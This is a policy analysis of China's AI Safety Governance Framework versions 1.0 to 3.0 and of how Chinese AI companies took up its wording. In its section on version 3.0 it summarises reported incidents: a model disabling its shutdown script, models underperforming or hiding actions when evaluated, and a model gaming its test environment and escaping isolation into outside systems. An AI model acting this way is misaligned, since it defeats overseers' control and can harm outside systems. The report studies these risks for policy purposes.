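# How Chinese AI companies took up the AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 and 2.0

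## What the framework is and how its uptake can be judged

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese guidance document published by National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI. TC260 published version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. Each version lists risks, from biased training data to loss of human control over AI, and sets out countermeasures. Companies are not legally required to follow any of the three versions.

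Companies are nevertheless among the framework's intended readers, and some of them helped to write it. It is hard to establish whether they then used its vocabulary in their own documents, which firms did so, and whether the framework was the reason. A developer can write about loss of control or AI-assisted weapons without having read any TC260 document, and even one that has read them may have several other reasons to use the same words.

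### Issuing bodies and release dates

TC260 is part of China's standards system and was formed by the Standardization Administration, according to China Daily's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). It works on the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and AI regulator. All three versions came out during the national Cybersecurity Week. Version 1.0 appeared in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 in Kunming on 15 September 2025. Version 3.0 appeared in Jinan on 14 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

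Accounts of version 2.0's release credit different bodies because CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting, but the CAC's announcement describes the result as a technical document of TC260. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, includes an English version of that announcement in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European standards office in China, names TC260 alone. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) credits CNCERT/CC together with research institutes and companies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, names both CNCERT/CC and TC260 as publishers and places both under the CAC.

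TC260 took over the organising for version 3.0, but the regulator behind the project stayed the same. The official notice, carried on the state news agency's site (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the contributors and does not mention CNCERT/CC.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divided risks into two categories, those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use, and gave advice to four groups: developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. According to SESEC, version 2.0 added a third category for wider effects on society, introduced five grades of risk from low to extremely serious, and rearranged the advice by stage of a system's life. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three categories and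 adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

### Guidance beside binding rules

TC260 presented version 1.0 as "technical guidance", according to China Daily (2024). Its ten recommendations for developers and ten for service providers are all phrased with "should", and TC260 attached no penalty to any of them. Even the firmer measures, such as registering systems above a certain computing capacity, are phrased as things "we should" do, and another body would have to turn them into rules. Geopolitechs calls the first version a toolbox, and Sheehan and Singer say the second is not a binding regulatory document.

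Companies' binding obligations come from other rules, chiefly, for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other central regulators issued them on 10 July 2023 for services offered to the public of mainland China, and they took effect on 15 August, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers, among other things, to respect people's privacy, reputation and personal information, to avoid harming their physical and mental health, and to take effective steps to make services more transparent and their output more accurate. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules, with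 data privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs as supplementary concerns. When a Chinese developer writes about illegal content or user privacy, the Measures are therefore a more likely reason than the framework, but the legal reason for a passage about AI that copies itself is less obvious.

The line between the two kinds of text is not fixed, however. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which is also voluntary, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Some evidence supports this expectation. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 issued a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and within nine months some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft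 a formal standard for grading AI risks. More recently, China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard. A company may therefore use the framework to anticipate its future obligations.

### Foreign diplomacy or domestic standards

Observers disagree about whether the CAC wrote the framework mainly for foreign governments or for people in China. Silence from Chinese companies would be unremarkable if the framework was meant mainly for foreign governments. If it was meant for a domestic audience, companies are part of that audience, and their response is a fair measure of how well it worked.

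Much evidence supports the diplomatic reading. The opening paragraph of version 1.0 presents the framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals that China put to other countries in 2023, and its list of intended partners puts governments and international organisations ahead of companies. Version 1.0 also calls for an international AI body within the United Nations framework and for cooperation through APEC, the G20 and BRICS. TC260 published both versions in Chinese and English. State media took up the international theme. It appears in the headline of *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), and *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reported the view of Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, that version 2.0 offers "a China solution to global AI governance".

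Sheehan and Singer weigh part of this evidence and reach the opposite conclusion, that the framework is primarily a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy. They give two reasons. Version 1.0 led to Chinese standards, so its main effects were domestic. The CAC also released version 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week, a thoroughly domestic event, although the UN General Assembly met the following week, and China used the UN meetings to launch a different document, the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative. They conclude that abroad, the framework lets China lead by example but isn't meant to prepare for any particular agreement.

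The argument from the record seems the stronger of the two. Cybersecurity Week is the CAC's own yearly event, so the regulator might well launch its documents there regardless of whom it hoped to reach. The record shows that standards bodies acted on the framework, but not whether developers did. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, bears more directly on developers because it describes the framework as applying primarily to the private sector.

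Version 3.0 has added evidence for both sides. The day after its release, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it in answer to a reporter's question about warnings from the US AI industry, a plainly diplomatic use, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Two days later, officials and experts explained it to a domestic audience in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on the website of China National Radio, and talked mostly about what companies should do. They said companies bear the main responsibility and should build safety into every step from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies outlined a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. He also called China's approach a practical reference for the rest of the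 world. Carnegie's reading still looks right as a matter of emphasis, so it is reasonable to look for company uptake.

### Four grades of uptake

"Uptake" could mean anything from a passing mention to a changed training procedure, so it helps to separate four grades.

- Citation: a company names the framework in a text of its own, for example a white paper, a share prospectus or a speech.
- Shared classification: a company sorts AI risks into the framework's families (inherent, application and, since version 2.0, derivative), whether or not it gives a source for the scheme.
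- Shared wording: a company uses phrases distinctive of the framework. One candidate is the run of fears in version 1.0 about AI that acquires outside resources by itself, replicates, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans.
- Practice: a company reports a measure that it has taken and ties that measure to the framework.

The tie to the framework is essential to the last of these definitions. Version 1.0 recommends that developers test models in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), keep commercial versions capable of reverting to earlier ones, and exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. A careful developer might do the first two without prompting. If a firm reports only that it runs sandbox tests, the report describes its engineering but doesn't show that TC260 influenced it. If the firm writes that it removed weapons data because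 the framework recommends this, the report counts as practice.

Citations and reports of practice are the only direct evidence of the framework's influence, because in them the company itself makes the connection. Both show that the company had the framework in mind when it wrote, but neither proves much more on its own. A citation shows that someone at the company knew of the document and thought it worth mentioning, perhaps only as a courtesy to a regulator. A report of practice comes from a company with an interest in how it is seen, and the company might have taken the same step anyway.

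Shared classification and shared wording are weaker evidence because two texts can resemble each other through a common source. TC260 had already published a technical document on AI safety in February 2024, seven months before the framework, and it became the basis of the national standard on generative AI services, according to the translator's note in *Cybersecurity Technology*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A company that worked from that document or the standard could produce a text that resembles the framework without having used it. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, The Standard reports, so similar wording in a later company text might come from that policy. Shared wording could also come from the international literature.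 Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks". And since companies took part in the drafting, TC260 may sometimes have taken the wording from them.

Resemblance to the framework is still some evidence that a company drew on it, and the evidence is stronger when the shared passage is longer and more unusual. The phrase "loss of control" on its own is almost no evidence. Four concerns in the same order as in TC260's text would be hard to attribute to chance, though the company might have taken them from another document that had copied them.

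Dates also help in judging uptake. A text from before 9 September 2024 cannot have drawn on the published framework, and one that used all three families of risk before September 2025 must have taken the third from somewhere other than version 1.0. This test requires the original documents, because even attentive commentators confuse the versions. Geopolitechs, for example, lists three families of risk for version 1.0, but TC260's text has two.

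Comparisons should also use the Chinese texts wherever possible, because English versions can differ where the originals agree, or agree where the originals differ. The word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", as the translator points out in CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. The Chinese drafters chose "security" for that title, although CSET mostly prefers "safety". TC260's own English also varies. In the table of contents of version 3.0, 衍生 appears as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

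The four grades probably miss some influence. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an opinion piece on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, describes a chain of influence from the framework to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to what companies do. An opinion piece is weak evidence for such an orderly process, but the general route is plausible because TC260 has turned guidance into standards before. A company influenced this way would cite the standard and might never mention the framework.

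If a search finds no mention of the framework by a company, relevant documents may still exist, so the result does not show that the company ignored it. The company's assessments of its own models may be held unpublished by the company or a regulator. Other documents appear only in Chinese, on pages that search engines cover badly or that the company later takes down.

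## How the three versions word loss of control and misuse

Version 1.0 lists AI escaping human control last among 26 risks. In version 3.0, TC260 describes models that had reportedly refused to shut down and broken out of test environments. The wording on misuse changed less, although version 2.0 adds an unusual phrase about weapons. Because the three texts differ, readers can sometimes tell from a phrase in a company document which version its writer could have used.

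### Version 1.0: two families of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 13 inherent risks and 13 application risks. The inherent risks come from models and algorithms, from data, and from the systems on which models run. They include opaque reasoning, poisoned training data and made-up answers, but also foreign export restrictions on chips. TC260 divided the application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The cognitive risks concern what people come to believe, for instance when personalised services show them only what suits their existing preferences.

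Cyberattack, weapons and uncontrollable AI are all application risks, but each is in a different group. Cyberattack is item 3.2.1(d), in the cyberspace group. TC260 described attackers using AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails, which lowers the skill needed for an attack and makes defence harder.

Version 1.0 covers weapons in item 3.2.2(c), a real-world risk whose title refers to "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", those with both civilian and military uses. The concern is that AI could greatly reduce the ability a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire or use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The item also covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities across many targets, so cyberattack appears twice in version 1.0, as an everyday abuse and as a threat to national security.

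Uncontrollable AI is item 3.2.4(c), the last of the ethical risks, after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. TC260 described it in one sentence, in which AI acquires external resources on its own, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and attempts to seize control from humans. The item's title places this "in the future", and no other risk title in the document has that qualification. This suggests that the drafters saw uncontrollable AI as a speculative matter for ethics and not yet as an engineering problem. Its last place doesn't prove that they thought the risk small, because TC260 did not present the list as a ranking.

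The body of TC260's English text uses "loss of control" only once, in item 3.2.2(a), which lists it with degraded performance and interruptions as something that improper use or an outside attack can cause in, for example, a self-driving car. The phrase there refers to malfunction. Item 3.2.4(c) is about humans losing command but doesn't use the phrase, so a reader searching for it will miss that item. The Chinese word, 失控, is also ambiguous. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of 失控 for AI in Chinese writing. It gives the general word two meanings: a person or machine no longer works according to set rules or human wishes, or humans lose the ability to operate and manage something. A Chinese carmaker that writes about 失控 may well mean malfunction.

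### What version 1.0 recommended against each risk

The weapons item has the most specific countermeasures. Besides keeping weapons data out of training, TC260 wanted better ways to trace the end use of AI systems, to prevent people from using them to make weapons of mass destruction. It also recommended limiting each service to what its users need and removing features that people might abuse.

The two measures under the cyberspace heading barely address AI-assisted attacks. One protects a running model from interference and tampering, and the other makes sure an AI system follows the law when its output contains personal information or important data. Neither deals with a customer who asks a chatbot for malicious code. The advice on removing features that can be abused comes closer to doing so, as does a recommendation that providers include in their contracts a right to end the service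 when they detect misuse.

TC260 offered even less against uncontrollable AI. Its measures against ethical risks are to filter data and check outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety with emergency controls. It listed nothing against self-replication or the acquisition of resources. It does advise developers to use "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep ethical risks controllable, which a generous reader could take to cover uncontrollable AI, since that counts as an ethical risk. The clearest demand for human control is in the advice to users in key sectors, with no equivalent in the advice to developers. Those users should keep AI under human authorisation and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

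The advice on weapons data was specific enough that a developer could follow it exactly and report having done so. But version 1.0 gave developers almost nothing definite to do about loss of control, so a company that reported no measures against it before September 2025 was not necessarily ignoring TC260.

### The supposed third family in version 1.0

Geopolitechs mistakenly attributes a third family to version 1.0, derivative risks, and gives job losses, the electricity consumption of data centres, students' loss of creativity and self-aware AI as examples. Version 1.0 mentions self-awareness and changing views on employment, but as ethical risks within the application family. Its risks do not include the electricity consumption of data centres or students' loss of creativity.

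In an interview in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, dates the third family of risks to version 2.0, as SESEC does. He associates version 1.0 with inherent (内生) and application (应用) risks, and version 2.0 with the addition of derivative (衍生) risks, such as effects on employment and ethics. Geopolitechs published its summary after version 2.0 came out and probably attributed the newer scheme to version 1.0.

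The mistake is easy to make because version 1.0 already contained some of the third family's material under another name. Tracing company texts depends on the name, though. A company that wrote about AI's effects on jobs in early 2025 could have found the subject in version 1.0, but not a family called "derivative risks".

### Version 2.0: loss of control becomes a principle

Version 2.0 added a principle on trustworthy application and the prevention of loss of control. It is principle 1.5 in version 3.0, under the heading 可信应用、防范失控. In a commentary summarised by China Daily (2025), Beijing Institute of Technology professor Hong Yanqing interpreted the principle as meant to make sure that AI stays safe and dependable as it evolves, that people remain in charge of it, and that it never escapes them in a way that endangers humanity's survival or progress. Wang Yingchun, quoted in the same article,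 also explained the principle in terms of preventing loss of control.

Hong went further in a Chinese-language explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote. He counted the treatment of extreme risks among the most important updates and wrote that it brought existential risks "into policy considerations", giving AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour as examples. Both examples were already in version 1.0, but Hong is right that version 2.0 gave such risks more prominence, because a principle applies to the whole document, unlike the last item of a long list.

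A new appendix supports this principle. It sets out fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, and Sheehan and Singer report that loss of control is at the top of the list. TC260 wrote there that developers and operators should build a system of human control into critical stages, so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". The appendix also covers value alignment, which means making a system's goals match human values. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically, and "one-click control". These suggestions gave developers specific measures to install and report from September 2025. In version 1.0, TC260 had asked for emergency controls on AI in key sectors and for emergency plans and drills in general, but it had not named any shutdown mechanism.

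After version 1.0, TC260 also began to write about catastrophic risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (November 2025) distinguishes two routes to an AI disaster: malicious actors gain the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or an AI evades its creators and gathers resources and power. According to the paper, the TC260 framework recognises both and calls for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. Version 1.0 contains no such call, and the paper appeared ten months before version 3.0, so TC260 must have added the phrase in version 2.0. It is also in version 3.0, as 灾难性风险的共识性准则.

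#### Weapons knowledge, open models and grading

The weapons passage in version 2.0 uses the phrase "loss of control" to describe a misuse risk. TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", in the English wording that Sheehan and Singer quote. It was concerned that extremist groups and terrorists might obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. The spread of dangerous knowledge is therefore a third possible meaning of "loss of control" in the framework, besides a malfunctioning machine and an AI beyond human command. A search that treats every use of the phrase as concern about runaway AI would wrongly include this passage.

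Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the most detailed acknowledgement by the Chinese government that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. The countermeasure they cite, keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training, is almost word for word the one from version 1.0. It doesn't fully address the new concern, because a model can still retrieve documents it never saw in training. A careful developer would also have to restrict what the model can look up.

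Version 2.0 lists two main risks from open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. One is that flaws in a base model spread to all the products that others build on it, a risk TC260 had already listed in version 1.0 for foundation models in general. The other, new in version 2.0, is that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open models, but find the proposed countermeasure, a stronger assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying. It is poorly suited to stopping criminals, who would not submit their models for assessment. The subject is delicate because Chinese developers publish many open models, and TC260 itself encouraged open-source release in version 1.0.

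The derivative family covers effects that no single company causes. SESEC lists job replacement, pressure on energy and resources, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation. The wording on labour also became blunter. In 2024, TC260 wrote that AI would change traditional views on employment, while version 2.0 says that labour loses value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labour falls significantly, according to Sheehan and Singer. Version 2.0 still includes self-aware AI, as Geopolitechs notes.

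Version 1.0 only recommended classifying and grading AI systems. In version 2.0, TC260 supplied a method, which places a risk on the five-grade scale according to how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A separate standard is to provide the details. The same model can therefore be low risk as an office writing aid and much higher risk in the control system of a national power grid. Leading Western developers, by contrast, usually base their safety policies on what a model is capable of, wherever people use it.

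### Version 3.0: agents and behaviour in tests

TC260 made the principle on loss of control more specific in version 3.0. The principle now lists agents whose behaviour gets out of control (智能体行为失控) first among the dangers to prevent, and ends with the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times. The preface also expresses concern that AI has begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), and that people may fail to foresee or steer the result.

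The list of risks changed more than the principle. Among the inherent risks of models, TC260 placed a new item on behaviour that departs from expectations (行为偏离预期). To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and external resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

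- A model that received a shutdown instruction altered or disabled the shutdown script and went on with its task.
- A model that noticed it was under evaluation deliberately performed worse or concealed what it had done, in order to get a more favourable result.
- A model exploited weaknesses in its test environment to raise its score, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

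TC260 did not name the models or their developers in the box, but the change from 2024 is large. Version 1.0's sentence about a distant future began with the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Version 3.0 lists this as a present defect of models, in the same group as hallucination. It also keeps escape from human control among the derivative risks, so loss of control appears in version 3.0 as a principle, a technical flaw and a danger to society.

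Agents have their own section among the application risks, which lists four kinds of problem: abuse of identity and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Wen told CCTV News that TC260 singled out agents and embodied AI, such as robots, because agents' actions in virtual space now affect the physical world. The section on embodied AI uses 失控 in a mechanical sense, for a single warehouse machine or a group of drones that goes wrong and sets off wider failures.

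Agents also make misuse harder to distinguish from loss of control. In version 1.0, the attacker in a cyberattack was a person with an AI tool. TC260 kept that case and added autonomous attacks (自主化网络攻击威胁), in which an agent with a legitimate goal oversteps its rules and attacks a system by itself, without anyone deliberately misusing it. The OhmyNews column compares the safeguards in the new appendix on agents to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk operations, and the operator withdraws its credentials when it is taken out of service.

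### Phrases that help to trace the framework

The table sets the wording of the versions side by side. The English phrases in quotation marks come from TC260's own translations.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families of risk | Inherent (内生) and application (应用) | Adds derivative (衍生) | Keeps all three |
| Loss of control (失控) | Last of the ethical risks: AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" | A principle on preventing it; an appendix on trustworthy AI (可信人工智能) | Agents' loss of control (智能体行为失控) in the principle; behaviour that departs from expectations (行为偏离预期) among the inherent risks |
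| Misuse | "Misuse, abuse, and malicious use"; weapons as "dual-use items and technologies" | Spread of weapons knowledge; "malicious models" built on open-source ones | The same three terms in Chinese (误用、滥用、恶用); attacks that agents begin themselves |
| Main countermeasures | Exclude weapons data from training; trace end use | Keep the data exclusion; add circuit breakers and one-click control | For agents: identity, minimal permissions, human approval |
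| Phrases to trace | Resources, self-replication, self-awareness, power, seizure of control, in that order | Loss of control over weapons knowledge; the three families together; circuit breakers beside one-click control | 智能体行为失控; 行为偏离预期 |

Version 1.0's sequence is a good marker of the framework's influence mainly because it includes self-awareness. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* defines a loss-of-control event by autonomous resource acquisition, self-replication and amassing power, and does not mention self-awareness. A company text with only those three elements could come from the international literature. A text that puts self-awareness between replication and power-seeking is much more likely to derive from TC260, directly or through an intermediary. The intermediary could be a newspaper. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters, attributes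 resource acquisition, replication and power-seeking to the framework but omits self-awareness.

The best single marker for version 2.0 is its reference to "loss of control" over weapons knowledge, an odd expression where most writers would say proliferation or misuse. The list of weapons can also help identify a company's source. Western developers usually write of CBRN, which includes radiological weapons, while the weapons passages in versions 1.0 and 2.0 have missiles instead. A company that writes "CBRN" has probably taken the term from abroad. Including missiles is weaker evidence that a company drew on the framework, because it may come from the language of export control, which TC260 also mentions in version 1.0.

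Grading can also serve as a marker if a company applies the three factors together or copies the five-grade scale of low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. "Trustworthy AI" and "AI for good" cannot serve as markers because, according to China Daily, Hong described them as international consensus concepts to which China was responding.

Over time, some phrases lost their value as evidence that a company had taken up the framework. The appendix of version 2.0 reserves the final decision for humans, but Outlook India reports that the May 2026 policy on AI agents does too. A company that used the phrase in summer 2026 might have been preparing for the policy. Version 3.0 had this problem from its first day, because Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had warned on 1 September 2026 of frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems outside. TC260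 published nearly the same warning in version 3.0 two weeks later.

Companies have a reason to copy the wording closely. Wen expects regulators to measure companies against version 3.0, and he thinks companies that follow it will earn more trust from users. A firm that expects to be measured this way can make the comparison easier by using TC260's categories. It would then have adopted the framework's vocabulary, but that would be little evidence of how it trains or tests its models.

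### Two invented sentences, graded

The following sentences and the companies in them are invented. The sentences show how the four grades of uptake (citation, shared classification, shared wording and practice) apply to the kind of text companies publish.

In an invented example, Company A writes in a March 2026 model report, "We divide risks into inherent, application and derivative risks, and guard against loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons."

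Company A does not name the framework, so there is no citation. It uses all three families, which is shared classification, and its weapons phrase is close enough to version 2.0 to count as shared wording. There is no practice, because "guard against" does not specify what the company did. The date rules out version 3.0, and the third family and the weapons phrase rule out version 1.0 as the only source. Version 2.0 is the likely origin, although Company A could have copied another document that borrowed from it. The sentence should not count as evidence that Company A worries about AI escaping human control, because it refers only to losing control of knowledge that people might misuse.

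In an invented example, Company B writes in an annual report of April 2026, "In accordance with the AI Safety Governance Framework, we equipped our agent platform with a one-click shutdown to prevent loss of control."

This is both a citation and a report of practice, because Company B names a measure and ties it to the framework. It doesn't share a classification with the framework, and the only shared wording is "one-click", which is a slight match, since "loss of control" is too common a phrase to count. It is also unclear which risk the company has in mind, because a shutdown button is as useful against an agent stuck in a loop as against one that resists its operators. Company B doesn't say which version it followed, but the measure suggests version 2.0. If the same sentence had appeared in April 2025, it would still be a citation, but the claimed tie would be doubtful, because the only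 version at the time had no one-click control. The nearest recommendations in that version were emergency controls for AI in key sectors and, more generally, emergency plans and drills.

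## What Chinese companies said about these risks before September 2024

Chinese companies were already writing about loss of control and misuse when TC260 published version 1.0. Alibaba had defined both risks in a paper that summer. Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, had signed an international commitment on severe AI risks in May. In February, more than a dozen companies had helped TC260 draft a different document, which mentions AI that replicates itself. A later company text that only repeats these ideas is therefore not evidence that its writer took them from the framework.

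### Alibaba's paper with Tsinghua

The most detailed company text of the period is a draft paper, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and China's Proposals"). Two employees of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, wrote it with two researchers from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

The paper is undated, but its text almost certainly predates version 1.0. It describes a UN resolution of July 2024 as adopted and a UN advisory body's final report as due that September. Xue Lan, who heads the Tsinghua institute, described the paper at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 4 July, according to 史 (2024) in the Wenhui Daily article *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识*.

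Tsinghua and Alibaba define loss-of-control risk (失控风险) as the risk that technical defects cause AI to go out of control at any point from design to use. Their examples are self-driving cars, robots and other machines that act in the physical world, which sounds like ordinary malfunction. But they also worry that people will deploy large models before fully understanding them or being able to always control them, with unforeseeable, untraceable and possibly catastrophic consequences. 史's summary of the problems Xue's team had identified lists malfunction and loss of control separately, so the team probably meant more than a machine breaking down. Still, the paper doesn't describe an AI that copies itself or seeks power.

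The paper briefly mentions operating errors and careless management as forms of misuse, then concentrates on military misuse and misuse by terrorists and extremist groups. It also opposes the use of AI for cyberattacks and disinformation. Its recommendations group loss of control, malicious use and abuse in one phrase (失控、恶用和滥用). The same phrase in an Alibaba text from 2025 could have come from Alibaba's own earlier work.

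The paper contains a rough forerunner of the framework's first two families of risk. A table of open questions separates risks of the AI system itself from risks that the system enables, and existential risks from ordinary ones. Tsinghua and Alibaba compiled the table from experts' remarks at public and closed academic meetings, including some at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Chinese academics were evidently discussing such a division before TC260 published its own. But the paper does not use TC260's terms 内生 (inherent) and 衍生 (derivative), and it mentions "application risks" (应用风险) only in passing. Job losses and unfair distribution, which TC260 later put in the third family, appear only as public concerns.

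Alibaba used this vocabulary without supporting strict regulation. The paper warns governments against treating possible risks as if they already existed, and it concludes that failing to develop AI is the greatest risk. The company tools it describes deal with personal data, content, model security and intellectual property. It notes that some leading experts want red lines for AI, including one for systems that begin to deceive, but it reports no company test for deception.

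Companies were using some broader terms even earlier. In 2023 Alibaba published a white paper on generative AI that, according to Tsinghua and Alibaba, proposed to classify and govern risks over a system's whole life cycle. They also report that the AI principles of Alibaba, Tencent and SenseTime, like those of Google and Microsoft, generally included being "safe and controllable" (安全可控). A company's later references to the life cycle or controllability are therefore not evidence that it took up the framework.

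### Zhipu's signature in Seoul

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to the list in the UK Government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In the same release, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that developers must "align AI systems with human values and ethical standards". A Chinese developer had therefore spoken publicly about alignment, too, before TC260 recommended "alignment algorithms" in version 1.0.

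The commitments themselves are about procedure. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the text. Each company promised three things:

- to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025
- to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable
- not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

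Companies are also to consider "foreseeable use and misuse" in their risk assessments. The text doesn't mention loss of control, and the post's writer regretted that it had nothing on scheming, alignment or control. Zhipu's signature is good evidence that it had accepted the idea of thresholds, but doesn't show that it was worried about AI escaping human control.

If Zhipu later published capability thresholds, the Seoul commitments would be a more likely source than TC260's framework. If the same document also cited the framework, that citation would be harder to interpret. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are to define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", so Zhipu could cite a Chinese government text as part of meeting those commitments.

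The UK had added organisations to the list of signatories by 7 February 2025, according to the update note on the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company on the current list may therefore not have signed before version 1.0.

### The West Bund Dialogue

A third text, the founding statement of 西岸对话 (the West Bund Dialogue), was backed by more Chinese companies but contains much less about risk. Research institutes belonging to Alibaba, Tencent, China Mobile and SenseTime, together with Huawei, joined universities and public bodies in founding this Shanghai network on AI safety and governance in July 2024. The statement lists four principles (public benefit, respect for science, responsibility and agility) and promises regular discussions, shared case studies and exchanges with other countries.

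The statement does not contain the word 失控 (loss of control). It does contain 滥用 (abuse) and 误用 (misuse), but they refer to the abuse of shared public goods that the members hope to create for AI safety. A keyword search would wrongly count that sentence as a statement about dangerous uses of AI. The statement does say that responsibilities should match the level of risk, an idea that TC260 developed in its grading scheme.

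The statement is weak evidence of whether Tencent or Huawei was interested in loss of control, because more than two dozen institutions signed it and such texts usually keep to what everyone can accept. Extreme risk was not an unusual topic in Shanghai that month. Another reporter, writing on the same newspaper page as Shi, counted at least ten high-level forums on safety and governance at the World AI Conference. At the opening, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recalled the 2023 appeal by hundreds of scientists to give AI risk the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

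### Diplomatic texts as a common source

Much of the language that these companies and TC260 both used was already in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023. The Initiative calls on countries to fight "misuse and malicious use" of AI by terrorists, extreme forces and transnational criminal groups. It asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and proposes testing AI according to levels of risk. Tsinghua and Alibaba quote or cite it, as does the West Bund Dialogue.

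In the Chinese text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, the phrase is 恶用滥用 (malicious use and abuse). The ministry translated 滥用 as "misuse", but TC260 used "misuse" for 误用, which means wrong use. A company that writes "misuse" in English may therefore be translating either word, which matters for comparisons.

The phrase about human control is at least two years older than the Initiative. Tsinghua and Alibaba trace it to China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, which required that AI always remain under human control. A Chinese company that used the phrase in 2025 could therefore have been repeating it out of habit.

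At TC260's Standards Week in early November 2023, Gao Lin, a CAC official, proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for new standards, SESEC reports. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement the Initiative, so version 1.0 and the company texts of 2024 drew on the same document.

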